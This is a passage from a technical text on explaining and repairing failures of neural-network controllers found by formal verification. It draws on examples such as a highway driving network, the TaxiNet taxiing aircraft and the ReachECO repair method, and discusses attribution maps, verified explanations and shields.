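For each of the three causes they proposed, Prebet and colleagues observed something about the simulator or the network but inferred its effect on learning.

| Suspected cause | What they observed | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Front cars rarely brake hard | The traffic model seldom produces emergency stops, and the network crashes when one occurs | The network never learned to allow for them |
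| Full braking power | The simulator always applies the strongest brakes, although the specification permits weaker ones | The network learned to rely on strong brakes |
| Narrow range of starting states | Many permitted starting states lead to crashes, even in default traffic | Training covered only a small part of the permitted range |

The arithmetic alone makes the braking power explanation plausible. At a gap of 40 m in the example above, holding speed is safe with brakes of 5 m/s² but unsafe with brakes of 3 m/s². Training with only the stronger brakes would not teach a network to avoid holding speed at that gap.

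The network crashed far more often when the front car braked hard, but this evidence is harder to interpret because hard braking is a more difficult test for any controller, whatever its training. The 538 crashes in default traffic need another explanation, because front cars seldom brake hard there and the network's car has full braking power. They fit the third cause best, since those simulations began in states that may not have appeared in the network's training. A simple test would be to count how many training runs started inside the failing regions.

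Other studies found the same kind of failure. Both controllers that Humeniuk and colleagues tested had trained among cars that follow the same traffic model, and both sometimes failed to brake for a slowing car. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in random wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of the input space, because it could not handle unlikely gusts. These results support the idea that networks learn little about events that are rare in training, but they do not rule out other causes. For example, Humeniuk and colleagues also rewarded their controllers for high speed, which could by itself discourage braking.

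A stronger test would change one suspected cause at a time. Three causes give eight combinations, so a developer could train several networks for each combination and compare their failing regions. This is practical because networks this small can be retrained quickly, though verifying each network would add a few hours.

### The retrained network

Prebet and colleagues instead changed the training in several ways at once. Each car in the traffic now had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at every decision, so about 80% of cars would start one within ten decisions. At least 80% of runs began in a state from which a crash was avoidable. The network was smaller, with two layers of 16 units, which made it easier to verify. The researchers also assumed that its car always had full brakes.

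| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs behind a hard-braking car | 996, with weak brakes | 0, with full brakes |
| Cars covered by the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from those regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from those regions, hard-braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

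The retrained network did much better in random tests, but simulations from its counterexamples produced more crashes. This does not mean that it was more dangerous, because the second check covered more cars, the networks divided the inputs differently, and all the starting states came from places where the network in question was known to fail. For the same reasons, the drop from 14,917 regions to 11,059 does not measure progress. A fair comparison would measure how much of the same set of states each network fails in.

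Some of the crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 cases in default traffic and 40 with a hard-braking front car, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could from the start. This happened because the simulator moves the cars in small time steps and treats their speed as constant within each step. For example, a car that brakes from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If a simulator updates ten times a second and moves the car at its old speed before reducing it, the car travels 10.5 m, and with a hundred updates a second it travels 10.05 m. When Prebet and colleagues used smaller steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but in almost all cases the car still crashed when the network controlled it.

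The remaining failures therefore have some other cause. The training may still have been too narrow, because the researchers had to thin out the traffic to get enough safe starting states, while the check also covered crowded roads. Or the smaller network may have been unable to represent the safe boundary closely enough, in which case more varied traffic would not help. The list of failing regions fits both explanations, so the developer can only choose between them by examining how the network uses its inputs.

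## Explaining the neural network's part in the failure

To understand why the network chose an unsafe output, developers need to know which inputs the output depended on. A list of failing states does not show this, and neither does a list of the objects that led to one crash. If the inputs are a few measured quantities, such as gap and speed, a verifier can sometimes prove which of them mattered. If they are camera pixels, it is often more useful to work out which of the network's mistakes the rest of the system can tolerate.

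### Attribution scores

An attribution method gives each input a score for its influence on the output. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. For images, developers usually view the scores as a heat map over the pixels.

The toy car's network with two units, v = −4 · max(0, p − 1) + 4 · max(0, p − 3), shows how hard such scores can be to interpret. At 3.5 m it outputs −8 m/s, which is unsafe. The output is constant around that point, so the gradient gives position a score of zero, even though position is the network's only input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient between a baseline and the actual input, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0 m, where the car stands still, position gets a score of −8, the whole output. With a baseline of 5 m, where the output is also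 −8, position gets a score of zero. All three scores are correct, but "why so fast?" has no single answer until the developer decides what to compare 3.5 m with.

Other methods average the gradient over noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad), fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input (LIME and SHAP), or change the rules for tracing influence back through the layers.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested which faults these scores reveal by planting faults in image classifiers. In one test, every bird appeared in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps revealed this fault. They were much less useful when 10% of the training images had the wrong label, because the maps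 for those images looked much the same as the maps from a network trained with the right labels. Maps from the methods that change the tracing rules hardly depended on the network's upper layers, so they would not reveal a bug that had reset those layers.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers deciding whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier. For the network that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the explanation method, and some participants still recommended it. Participants rejected the network trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

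In the background test, the researchers knew what to look for. Developers often don't, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that situation too. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A tester who had an X-ray with the tag could confirm from the heat map that the network used it. A tester who did not suspect tags might look only at X-rays without one, and on those the maps from faulty and sound networks were too similar for a firm conclusion. The maps could also falsely indicate that a network relied on the tag. Reliance on blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

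In a second user study, with 200 people, no method helped participants who had not been told about possible false signals. Among those who had been told, only one method helped, and only when the signals were visible. It measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, so it requires a concept that someone can name. Some of the features networks use may not match any such concept.

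*Feature salience* (2026) suggests that attribution scores tend to be high on visually striking structures, whether or not those structures are informative. Brain lesions often stand out from the tissue around them, so a heat map centred on a lesion may look correct only because the lesion is conspicuous. The same could be true of a white line on dark tarmac, in which case a heat map centred on the line would be weak evidence that a taxiing network uses it.

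Some researchers have tried to choose or produce better saliency maps. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) tests how faithful attribution scores are to the network, and a smoothed form of integrated gradients did best in its tests on a classifier with a planted fault. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) changes how the network is trained and had 65 graduate students rate the resulting maps for sufficiency and trust. These ratings do not measure whether the maps would help anyone find a fault. For now, attribution is better for checking whether a suspected feature influences the network than for discovering which feature to suspect. The developer should compute the scores on inputs that contain the suspected feature, and for the output that the feature would favour.

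### Proving which inputs fixed the output

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) treats explanation and formal verification as distinct but related fields. Verified explanations combine them. A verified explanation is a set E of input features that, as long as they keep their values, provably fix the output while every other feature varies within a bound ε. For a network N and an input x, the condition is:

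N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i in E, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for i not in E

The set of all features always satisfies this, so the useful explanations are those from which no feature can be dropped.

Suppose a network chooses between holding speed and braking. Its three inputs are the gap g, the car's own speed v and the front car's speed w, scaled so that 1 means 100 m or 40 m/s. It holds its speed whenever this score is positive:

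s = 3g − 4v + 7w − 1.25

In the failing state, the gap is 30 m, the car drives at 24 m/s and the car in front at 20 m/s. The score is 0.9 − 2.4 + 3.5 − 1.25 = 0.75, so the car holds its speed. By the rule from the highway study, with both cars braking at 5 m/s² and one second between decisions, holding speed would be safe only if the gap were more than 46.6 m.

Let ε be 0.1, which is 10 m or 4 m/s. The standard algorithm starts with all inputs fixed and frees them one at a time:

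1. Free the gap. The score is lowest at 20 m, where it is 0.45. The output cannot change, so the gap stays free.
2. Free the car's own speed as well. In the worst case, 28 m/s, the score is 0.05. This input stays free too.
3. Free the front car's speed as well. At 16 m/s the score can fall to −0.65, and the network brakes. This input therefore has to stay fixed.

The front car's speed alone explains the network's decision. When the front car is travelling at 20 m/s, the network holds its own car's speed at every gap from 20 to 40 m and every starting speed from 20 to 28 m/s. At a gap of 20 m and a speed of 28 m/s, even braking at once might not prevent a crash. This proves that the network gives too little weight to the gap and its own car's speed, so the developer can check whether the training runs varied them enough.

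However, the explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm frees the inputs. If it frees the front car's speed first, the score can fall to 0.05, so it cannot free either of the other inputs. The explanation is then the gap and the car's own speed, which is just as valid as the first explanation but shares no inputs with it. The explanation also depends on the bound ε. When ε is 0.05, all three inputs together can lower the score by only 0.7, so none of them has to stay fixed.

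This example needs only arithmetic because the score is linear. With a real network, each step requires a verifier query, which may time out. The usual algorithm then keeps the feature fixed, as if the verifier had found a counterexample. The explanation's guarantee still holds, but the explanation may include features that don't matter.

### How far the proofs scale

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a program that makes this process much faster. FaVeX starts with the features that seem least likely to change the output. It tries to free many at once and halves the group when the proof fails. Once it finds a single feature it cannot free, it tests the rest one by one, because large groups of harmless features are unlikely from then on.

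FaVeX also saves time because each question to the verifier is almost the same as the last, so it can reuse the way the verifier split up the previous problem. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest last time and changes only the newly freed features. On a network with 100 units that classifies small colour photographs, freeing pixels one by one took 468 seconds per image, while FaVeX took 14 seconds. Both methods gave explanations of 204 pixels on average.

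The table gives FaVeX's average results for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each.

| Units in the network | Bound ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

For the two larger networks, De Palma and colleagues had to change the definition. With a limit of 60 seconds per question, the standard procedure took about four hours per image on the largest network and found no counterexamples. Its average explanation contained 452 pixels, all included only because the verifier had run out of time. The new definition lets undecided pixels keep varying while the program tests the others, which makes counterexamples easier to find. It produced counterexamples for an average of 207 pixels, which the developer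 can examine first, and left 249 undecided.

Even so, a set of 457 pixels covers more than half of the image, and few people could interpret it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead computes explanations on a simplified network and refines that network when an explanation is too coarse. For now, verified explanations are probably most practical for controllers that read a few measured quantities. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so explaining one of its outputs takes only five verification queries.

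### Proofs about one dangerous mistake

If a network mistakes a stop sign for a no-passing sign, the consequences are probably less serious than if it mistakes it for a 60 km/h limit. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, therefore let the user choose the dangerous alternative. Their method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the alternative's score. It then looks for the longest list, starting from the top of the ranking, for which

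l_y > u_t

holds when all the listed pixels vary by up to ε and the rest stay fixed. Here l_y is the lowest possible score for the correct class and u_t the highest possible score for the alternative. ViTaX finds the end of the list by repeated halving, so an image with 784 pixels needs about ten calls to the verifier.

ViTaX's guarantee is the reverse of the earlier one, because the listed features vary and the others stay fixed. In the three-input example, with braking as the alternative, the front car's speed ranks first. The network's output remains "hold speed" if the front car's speed changes by up to 4 m/s while the gap and the car's own speed stay the same. Letting the car's own speed vary too breaks the guarantee, so ViTaX would again return the front car's speed alone. A developer who confused the two kinds of explanation would draw the wrong conclusion from the same answer.

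On traffic signs, ViTaX took 47 seconds per image, compared with 1,536 for VeriX, an earlier method that frees features one at a time. ViTaX's lists had 31 features on average and VeriX's had 765. These lengths measure different things, though Wang and colleagues count the shorter lists as an advantage. A short ViTaX list means that the guarantee fails after a few influential pixels, which may be a sign of a fragile network or a cautious verifier. On one small network, for example, an exact solver certified 130 pixels on average, while a faster approximate one certified 111.

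The guarantee also covers only the chosen alternative, so the network might still classify the stop sign as some third sign. If the developer already knows which misclassification is dangerous, the speed probably justifies the narrower answer.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network can pass every test and still depend on an input that it should ignore. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove this in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. Suppose the toy car has a warning lamp, d (0 when off, 1 when on), that stayed off in every test. One network outputs v = −p and another v = −p − 5d. Their outputs are identical in every test, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and any other measure calculated from the test inputs, correct answers and network outputs. But if the lamp comes on at 4 m, the second network outputs −9 m/s, and after 0.5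 seconds the car is 0.5 m over the edge.

The proof of the theorem uses a pair of models like this. In a numerical check, the two made identical predictions on the test data, but the faulty one's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41 as the hidden input became active. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against such faults requires evidence about how it reaches its decisions. They propose measuring how sensitive the output is to each input and comparing the result with a trusted reference.

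Their experiments also suggest that checking uncertainty estimates and checking explanations catch different problems. They trained classifiers to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely. As the months passed, the classifiers' uncertainty estimates became less reliable, but their explanations changed little. With less training data, the explanations changed a lot, but the uncertainty estimates stayed reliable.

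The theorem is correct, but it covers only quantities calculated from sampled data. Shakhovska and colleagues include certified robustness, a proof that small changes to an input cannot change the output, among the guarantees that cannot detect the fault. The theorem does not support this, because certified robustness is a proof about a whole range of inputs. A verifier that lets d vary from 0 to 1 would find the faulty network's counterexample at 4 m. It would miss the fault only if the permitted range for d were too narrow, or if the specification assumed that the lamp was off.

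Access to the network's weights isn't always necessary either. An integrator who can only run the network could still test it with the lamp switched on. This kind of testing would be much harder with thousands of inputs and an unknown trigger.

The proposed sensitivity check can also fail. Suppose the faulty network outputs v = −p − 10 · max(0, d − 0.5). It is just as dangerous with the lamp on, but slightly changing d from 0 has no effect, so its gradients on the test data match those of the safe network. If the check does find that the lamp influences the speed, someone still has to decide whether it should, since a car might have good reason to react to a warning lamp. For a developer with a verifier, the most useful lesson is to list the inputs that never changed during testing and let them vary in the proof.

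### Cameras and the weakest assumption

All the proofs so far require a definition of which inputs are possible and which outputs are acceptable. Nobody can write one for camera images, because there is no formula for the pixel patterns that show an aircraft three metres to the right of a line. Small changes in light or weather also alter thousands of pixels at once.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoid the pixels altogether. They remove the camera and the network from the model and allow every possible output in their place. They then calculate which sequences of outputs keep the system safe:

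1. Combine the models of the controller and the vehicle with the specification, and let the network's estimate take any value at each step.
2. Mark the states that break the specification. Work backwards to find the estimates after which nothing the network does can prevent a failure.
3. Forbid those estimates and keep everything else.

The result is the weakest assumption A, which forbids no more than it must. If M is the controller and vehicle together, P is the specification and N is any combination of camera and network, then

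M ∥ N ⊨ P if and only if N ⊨ A

where ∥ means that the two run together. So a camera and network that satisfy A make the closed loop safe, and any that violate it can lead to a failure.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

The case study is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

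The model divides the taxiway into three zones, with the centre zone extending 2.7 m to each side of the line. It also distinguishes three headings, with "straight" meaning within about 11.7 degrees of the line's direction. The network can therefore return nine different estimates, and the controller turns each into one of three commands:

| Command | Estimates that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Go straight | Centre and straight; left and pointing right; right and pointing left |
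| Turn right | Left and straight; left and pointing left; centre and pointing left |
| Turn left | Right and straight; right and pointing right; centre and pointing right |

(One printed listing of the controller has the wrong zone in its first rule. The table follows the generated assumption, which agrees with the paper's text.)

The system is safe if the estimates are perfect. The next table shows what can go wrong in each state the aircraft can reach. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images. The last column combines these rates, assuming, as the paper's model does, that errors in position and heading are independent.

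| True position and heading | Commands that cause a failure | Chance of such a command |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | None | 0% |
| Centre, pointing left | Left | 0.2% |
| Centre, pointing right | Right | 10.4% |
| Left, straight | Left | 1.4% |
| Left, pointing left | Left or straight | 2.9% |
| Right, straight | Right | 12.1% |
| Right, pointing right | Right or straight | 25.7% |

#### Which errors matter

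The network's most common position error is harmless by itself. When the aircraft is in the left zone, the network places it in the centre 68% of the time. If the network gets the heading right, the controller steers the aircraft either straight along the taxiway or back from the edge, and both are safe. A developer who fixed the most frequent errors first would start with this one and improve safety very little.

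Heading errors are more serious, but their effect depends on where the aircraft is. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network wrongly classifies it as pointing left 30% of the time. In the left zone this does no harm, because the controller steers the aircraft right, towards the centre. In the right zone, if the network also places the aircraft in the centre, the same error makes the controller steer it right, off the taxiway.

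The order of the errors matters too. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and no single error can cause a failure from there. Two errors in a row can:

1. The network reports "centre, pointing left". The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft into the right zone, pointing right.
2. The network reports "centre, straight". The controller goes straight, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

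The second report would have been correct and safe one step earlier. An engineer who looked only at the last image before the failure would miss the first error, which put the aircraft in danger.

The developer should probably begin with images in which the aircraft points right, because the network recognises "pointing right" only 52% of the time, compared with 96% for "pointing left". From the start, the controller has about a 29% chance of wrongly turning right, and then about a 26% chance of giving a fatal command, or 7.6% for both. The mirror-image sequence to the left has a chance of only about 0.1%. The model is too crude for these figures to be accident rates. It lets a single decision move the aircraft by a whole zone, and it treats successive errors as independent, although consecutive images look alike and may well produce the same error again. But the difference between the two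 sides is large enough to guide the next step.

#### From an assumption to a test

The assumption can also specify which estimates are acceptable for a single image. When the aircraft is actually in the right zone and pointing right, only three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: "right, pointing right", "right, straight" and "centre, pointing right". Păsăreanu and colleagues derive such rules automatically and translate them back into metres and degrees. Developers can then test the network on labelled images and count only the errors that could lead to a failure. The company that supplied the case study is using the rules to help work out its requirements for the network.

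The calculation remains manageable with finer zones. With three zones, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, and the assumption has 7. With 101 zones, the numbers are 92,709 and 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds. (These are the sizes of a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, so that it can also serve as a runtime monitor.)

Nobody can yet prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, because that would again require a specification of its input images. Tests can only measure how often it violates the assumption on the available images.

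The assumption also does not explain why the network misreads a heading, but the developer can use it to choose which images to examine. Attribution is then more useful than it was at the start, because the developer can form a specific suspicion. In an earlier draft, Păsăreanu and colleagues mention skid marks, poor lighting and bad weather as reasons a centre line may be hard to see. If skid marks appear in many of the misread images, the developer can compute heat maps for those images, but a more direct test is to edit the marks out and run the network again. If removing the marks improves the network's estimates, and adding similar marks to other images worsens them, the developer has good evidence that the marks are a cause of the misreadings.

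## Repairing the controller and checking the explanation against the repair

The table lists the repairs developers can try when they suspect a particular cause, the diagnosis that favours each repair, and the damage each repair can do.

| Repair | Diagnosis that favours it | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network | Training lacked a kind of situation, so the network fails in many states | Behaviour that was correct before |
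| Patch the network locally | The controller works well except in a few known regions | What happens after the patched action, because the system now reaches new states |
| Add a shield | The cause is unknown or slow to fix, but there is a trusted model and a safe action | Performance, if the shield intervenes often |
| Correct the specification or model | The run is harmless, or the real system behaves differently | Every earlier proof that used the old version |
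| Narrow the conditions of use | No controller could avoid the failure, or it only starts from states that operators can exclude | Usefulness, and also safety if nobody enforces the limit |

Narrowing the conditions of use can be the simplest repair. A car travelling at 20 m/s cannot stop for an obstacle that appears 30 m ahead if it brakes at 5 m/s². At 13 m/s, it travels 13 m during a reaction time of one second and 13²/(2 × 5) = 16.9 m while braking, or 29.9 m in total. A speed limit of 13 m/s therefore restores the guarantee for any controller that brakes within a second, as long as the car stays within the limit wherever obstacles can appear that close.

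### Retraining on counterexamples

In counterexample-guided retraining, the developer verifies the controller, adds the counterexamples to the training data, retrains and verifies again. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), this loop ends when verification succeeds or a time limit passes. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train a controller together with a function used to prove it stable, and search for the states that most violate the proof's conditions.

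*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that the repair loop always finishes for linear models and single ReLU units with linear specifications, but can run forever for neural networks if the specification covers an unbounded set of inputs. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) points out that it is also unclear which counterexamples to train on and how many. Li and colleagues warn that the final network may be hard to verify. They suggest training on the verifier's own bounds, which steers the network towards behaviour that the verifier can prove safe.

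Retraining can also damage behaviour that was already correct, because all of a network's behaviour depends on the same weights. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, give the example of a care robot that reaches its patient in time from everywhere except the kitchen. After the repair, it reaches the patient in time from the kitchen too, but drives unsafely in the patient's bedroom.

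In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) measured this damage on an underwater vehicle. They divided its starting states into 2,000 regions. A verifier proved 141 of them safe, tests found failures in 896, and the other 963 remained undecided. A random search for better weights repaired 730 of the failing regions, but 9 of the 141 safe regions no longer passed verification. Their method, ISAR, rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail. It also repaired 730 regions, and every region that had passed verification still passed.

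On the mountain car, protecting the regions already proved safe led to fewer repairs. ISAR repaired 123 of 523 failing regions, compared with 189 for the unprotected search. However, ISAR kept all 366 regions that had been proved safe, while the unprotected search lost 29 of them.

A region counts as "repaired" here if all 100 runs sampled from it succeeded. After ISAR, the verifier could prove 173 of the underwater vehicle's regions safe, only 32 more than before. Most of the repaired regions therefore passed this sampling test but had no formal guarantee.

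If nobody has a model of the system, developers can collect training examples with a runtime monitor. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, did this for a delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. Their monitor flagged states that were unsafe or that broke a condition of the drone's barrier certificate, which can happen well before a collision. Retraining on 548 flagged states raised the share of time the drone spent in safe states from 93.99% to 99.13%. Retraining only on states that were already unsafe, of which there were 878, raised it to 96.61%, so early warnings were apparently more useful than additional examples of collisions. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the retrained controller, which could be worse than the original.

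### Why the last action may be the wrong one to change

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 70 m away, and its controller chooses an action once a second. The controller holds the speed constant, so the car crashes after 3.5 seconds. The table shows what would happen if the controller instead braked fully, at 5 m/s², from each decision onwards.

| Time of decision | Distance to obstacle | Result of full braking |
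|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 70 m | Stops with 30 m to spare |
| 1 s | 50 m | Stops with 10 m to spare |
| 2 s | 30 m | Hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 10 m | Hits the obstacle at 17 m/s |

The last decision before the crash is at 3 seconds, but changing it only makes the crash slower. The last decision that could have prevented the crash was two steps earlier. If the controller made ten decisions a second, that decision would be about 20 steps earlier.

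The losing set consists of the states from which no sequence of actions can prevent a failure. Here it contains every state in which the distance to the obstacle is at most v²/(2 × 5), where v is the car's speed. If developers know this formula, they can repair the controller one step at a time by forbidding any action that leads into the losing set. For most systems nobody has such a formula, and computing the losing set can be as hard as the original verification problem.

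### How ReachECO finds a repair

ReachECO, Kresse and colleagues' method, can start without knowing the losing set. It is named after the "engineering change orders" that chip designers use to make small corrections to finished circuits. It repairs controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and choose one fixed action for each. Kresse and colleagues use networks that learn in the usual way but can then run as exact digital circuits.

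The procedure works with boxes of states, each small enough to lie within one cell:

1. Start with boxes that cover every permitted starting state. For each box, compute an over-approximation of all the states the system can reach by the next decision, and of those it passes through on the way.
2. Split the result along the cell boundaries and repeat, until some box leads to an unsafe state or to a state already known to be losing.
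3. Look for another action for the failing box. The action must be safe, and if more than one step is required, every box it leads to must also have a safe action, and so on.
4. If there is no such action, go back to the box one step earlier and require safety for one more step.
5. Once every failure has a safe continuation, look for one controller that satisfies all the requirements together.
6. Add a patch that corrects the action in the chosen cells, and verify again from the earliest step that the change could affect.

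In the car example, step 2 fails at 10 m, where no action prevents the crash. ReachECO goes back to 30 m and requires two safe steps. Under full braking, the car stays clear of the obstacle for the first second but reaches it in the next, so ReachECO goes back to 50 m and requires three safe steps. Full braking now works: the car slows from 20 to 15, 10 and 5 m/s and is still 12.5 m from the obstacle after the third step.

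Step 5 is necessary because the repairs can conflict. Two failing boxes may lie in the same cell, with one needing a left turn and the other a right turn. Since a cell can have only one action, ReachECO keeps every safe continuation it finds and gives them all to a constraint solver. The solver looks for a compatible combination that stays close to the original controller. If there is none, ReachECO goes further back for some of the failures, where there may be more options.

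Verifying again in step 6 can expose new failures. In the example, the car can also stay safe for three steps by braking twice and then holding its speed at 10 m/s. That leaves it 10 m from the obstacle, exactly its stopping distance, so it can no longer avoid touching the obstacle. The next round of verification finds this failure, and the search starts again from there.

The procedure ends with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown". It certifies safety for a fixed number of steps or, if the system stops reaching new states, for an unlimited time. To save time, ReachECO merges boxes in the same cell, but this makes the approximation coarser and can produce failures that would not occur otherwise. When a merged box fails, ReachECO therefore repeats that step without merging and makes no repair if the failure disappears.

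### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO certifies is safe in the model, and that the procedure always ends if the constraint solver always returns an answer. They also prove a form of completeness. If some controller with the same cells would pass the same approximate check, and the search tries that controller's actions, ReachECO will find a certified controller.

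ReachECO can miss a safe repair because its safety check is approximate. If a controller could steer through a gap with 10 cm to spare, but the over-approximation is 20 cm too wide, ReachECO would reject the repair and might return "unknown". It can also miss a safe repair because it can't always search every option. With 11 actions to choose from, there are about 285 billion sequences of 11 steps, so ReachECO often has to limit its search to a few likely actions, such as full braking.

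### Results on three benchmarks

In the first benchmark, a car approaches another from behind. In the second, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit as it docks. In the third, a car steers around two obstacles.

| Benchmark | Before repair | Change to the controller | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 controllers | Crashes in 12% to 33% of 1,000 runs | Different action in 13% of states on average | 19 seconds on average |
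| Docking2D, 3 controllers | One broke the speed limit in 24% of runs from the certified starting region; the others never did | 0, 5 and 3,309 cells | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car2D, 1 controller | No failure in 1,000 runs, but verification failed | 39 cells | 42 seconds |

ReachECO certified all nine controllers, the cruise controllers for an unlimited time and the others until they reach their goal. The repaired cruise controllers never crashed in tests, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Most of the changes were near the edge of the losing set, which suggests that the original controllers mainly braked too late.

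One of the docking controllers could be certified without any changes, but only under narrower conditions of use. It broke the speed limit in 4.4% of runs that began on a wide circle around the dock but in none that began in a smaller region, and ReachECO certified it for that smaller region. No entrant in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition could certify even a smaller starting region, although they were working with a conventional network, which is harder to verify.

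ReachECO ran faster when it had more information about the losing set. On cruise control with starting distances of up to 30 m, it took 163 seconds on average when it did not record losing states, 29 seconds when it learned them as it ran, and 3 seconds when it had the exact formula for the set.

These are small problems, with only two to four state variables. The simulated cruise controller can also change the cars' relative speed by 100 m/s every second, about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the result is weak evidence about cars with real brakes. ReachECO does not cover ordinary neural networks, which can give a different output for every input, so developers would have to choose a suitable kind of controller before training.

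### ReachECO compared with retraining and single-step repair

Kresse and colleagues compared several methods on cruise control with starting distances of up to 100 m. The last column gives the share of states in which the repair changed the controller's action.

| Method | Knows the losing set? | Certified? | Time | States changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining, same kind of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
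| Retraining, ordinary network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| Local patch, ordinary network | Yes | Not checked | 88 s | 1% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary network | No | No | 47 s | 41% |

The first retraining method adapts a single-step repair from *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021). It trains the controller to brake in the states just before a failure, which works here only because the method has the formula for the losing set. It mixes in 100,000 safe examples to preserve the old behaviour, but the controller's action still changes almost everywhere. The reinforcement learning method rewards the network for keeping its distance, but every version still crashed in some runs that began close to the losing set.

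REASSURE makes a local patch by adding small networks that are active only around the failing regions. This patch changed the fewest states, but the network it repaired was already safer than most of the others. The available verifier could not handle the enlarged network, so there was no proof that the patch had worked. Before choosing a repair, developers should check that they can still verify the result.

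The comparison covers one simple task, and the retraining methods might do better with more careful tuning. But it supports using local repair when the failures are confined to known regions. If the training left out a whole class of situations, a developer might need thousands of patches, and retraining would probably make more sense.

### How shields work

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes the classical shield, which receives the current state and the action the network has chosen. If the action is on the list of safe actions for that state, the system carries it out. Otherwise, the shield replaces it with one from the list. Another kind of shield lets the network choose only from safe actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this for simple grid worlds by generating a model of the environment, calculating the risk of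 every action in every state, and blocking actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit.

If the environment is random, limiting the risk of each action may not keep the whole run safe. An agent that takes a 1% risk of an accident at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of having at least one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* points out that the common shields that limit risk this way provide no safety guarantee, and proposes shields that take the history of the run into account.

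*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes shields less dependent on a single known model by learning a range of possible models from data and permitting only behaviour that is safe in all of them. A shield built from a wider range has to forbid more behaviour.

A shield that often overrides the network can make the system perform badly, because control keeps switching between two components designed for different goals. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses the safety controller's interventions as training data, so that the network learns to avoid the situations that trigger them. Developers can therefore start with a shield and repair the network later. ReachECO's patch resembles a shield, since it overrides the controller in certain cells, but all the safety analysis happens before deployment.

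### Using a repair to test the explanation

A repair can also test whether the suspected cause was the real one. If it was, removing it should eliminate the failures it was supposed to explain and leave other behavior mostly unchanged. The developer needs to write down this prediction before the repair, because almost any result can seem to fit the explanation afterwards.

The toy car with the badly wired sensor shows that a repair can succeed even when the explanation is wrong. Suppose developers blame the training, so they add a penalty for high speed near the edge and retrain. They expect the car to slow down within 2.5 m of the edge and drive as before everywhere else. But the network has no information about where the edge is, so retraining can avoid the penalty only by slowing the car everywhere. If the penalty is heavy enough, the network will output 0 m/s. The rule p + Tv > 0 then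 holds for every positive p, so the proof succeeds.

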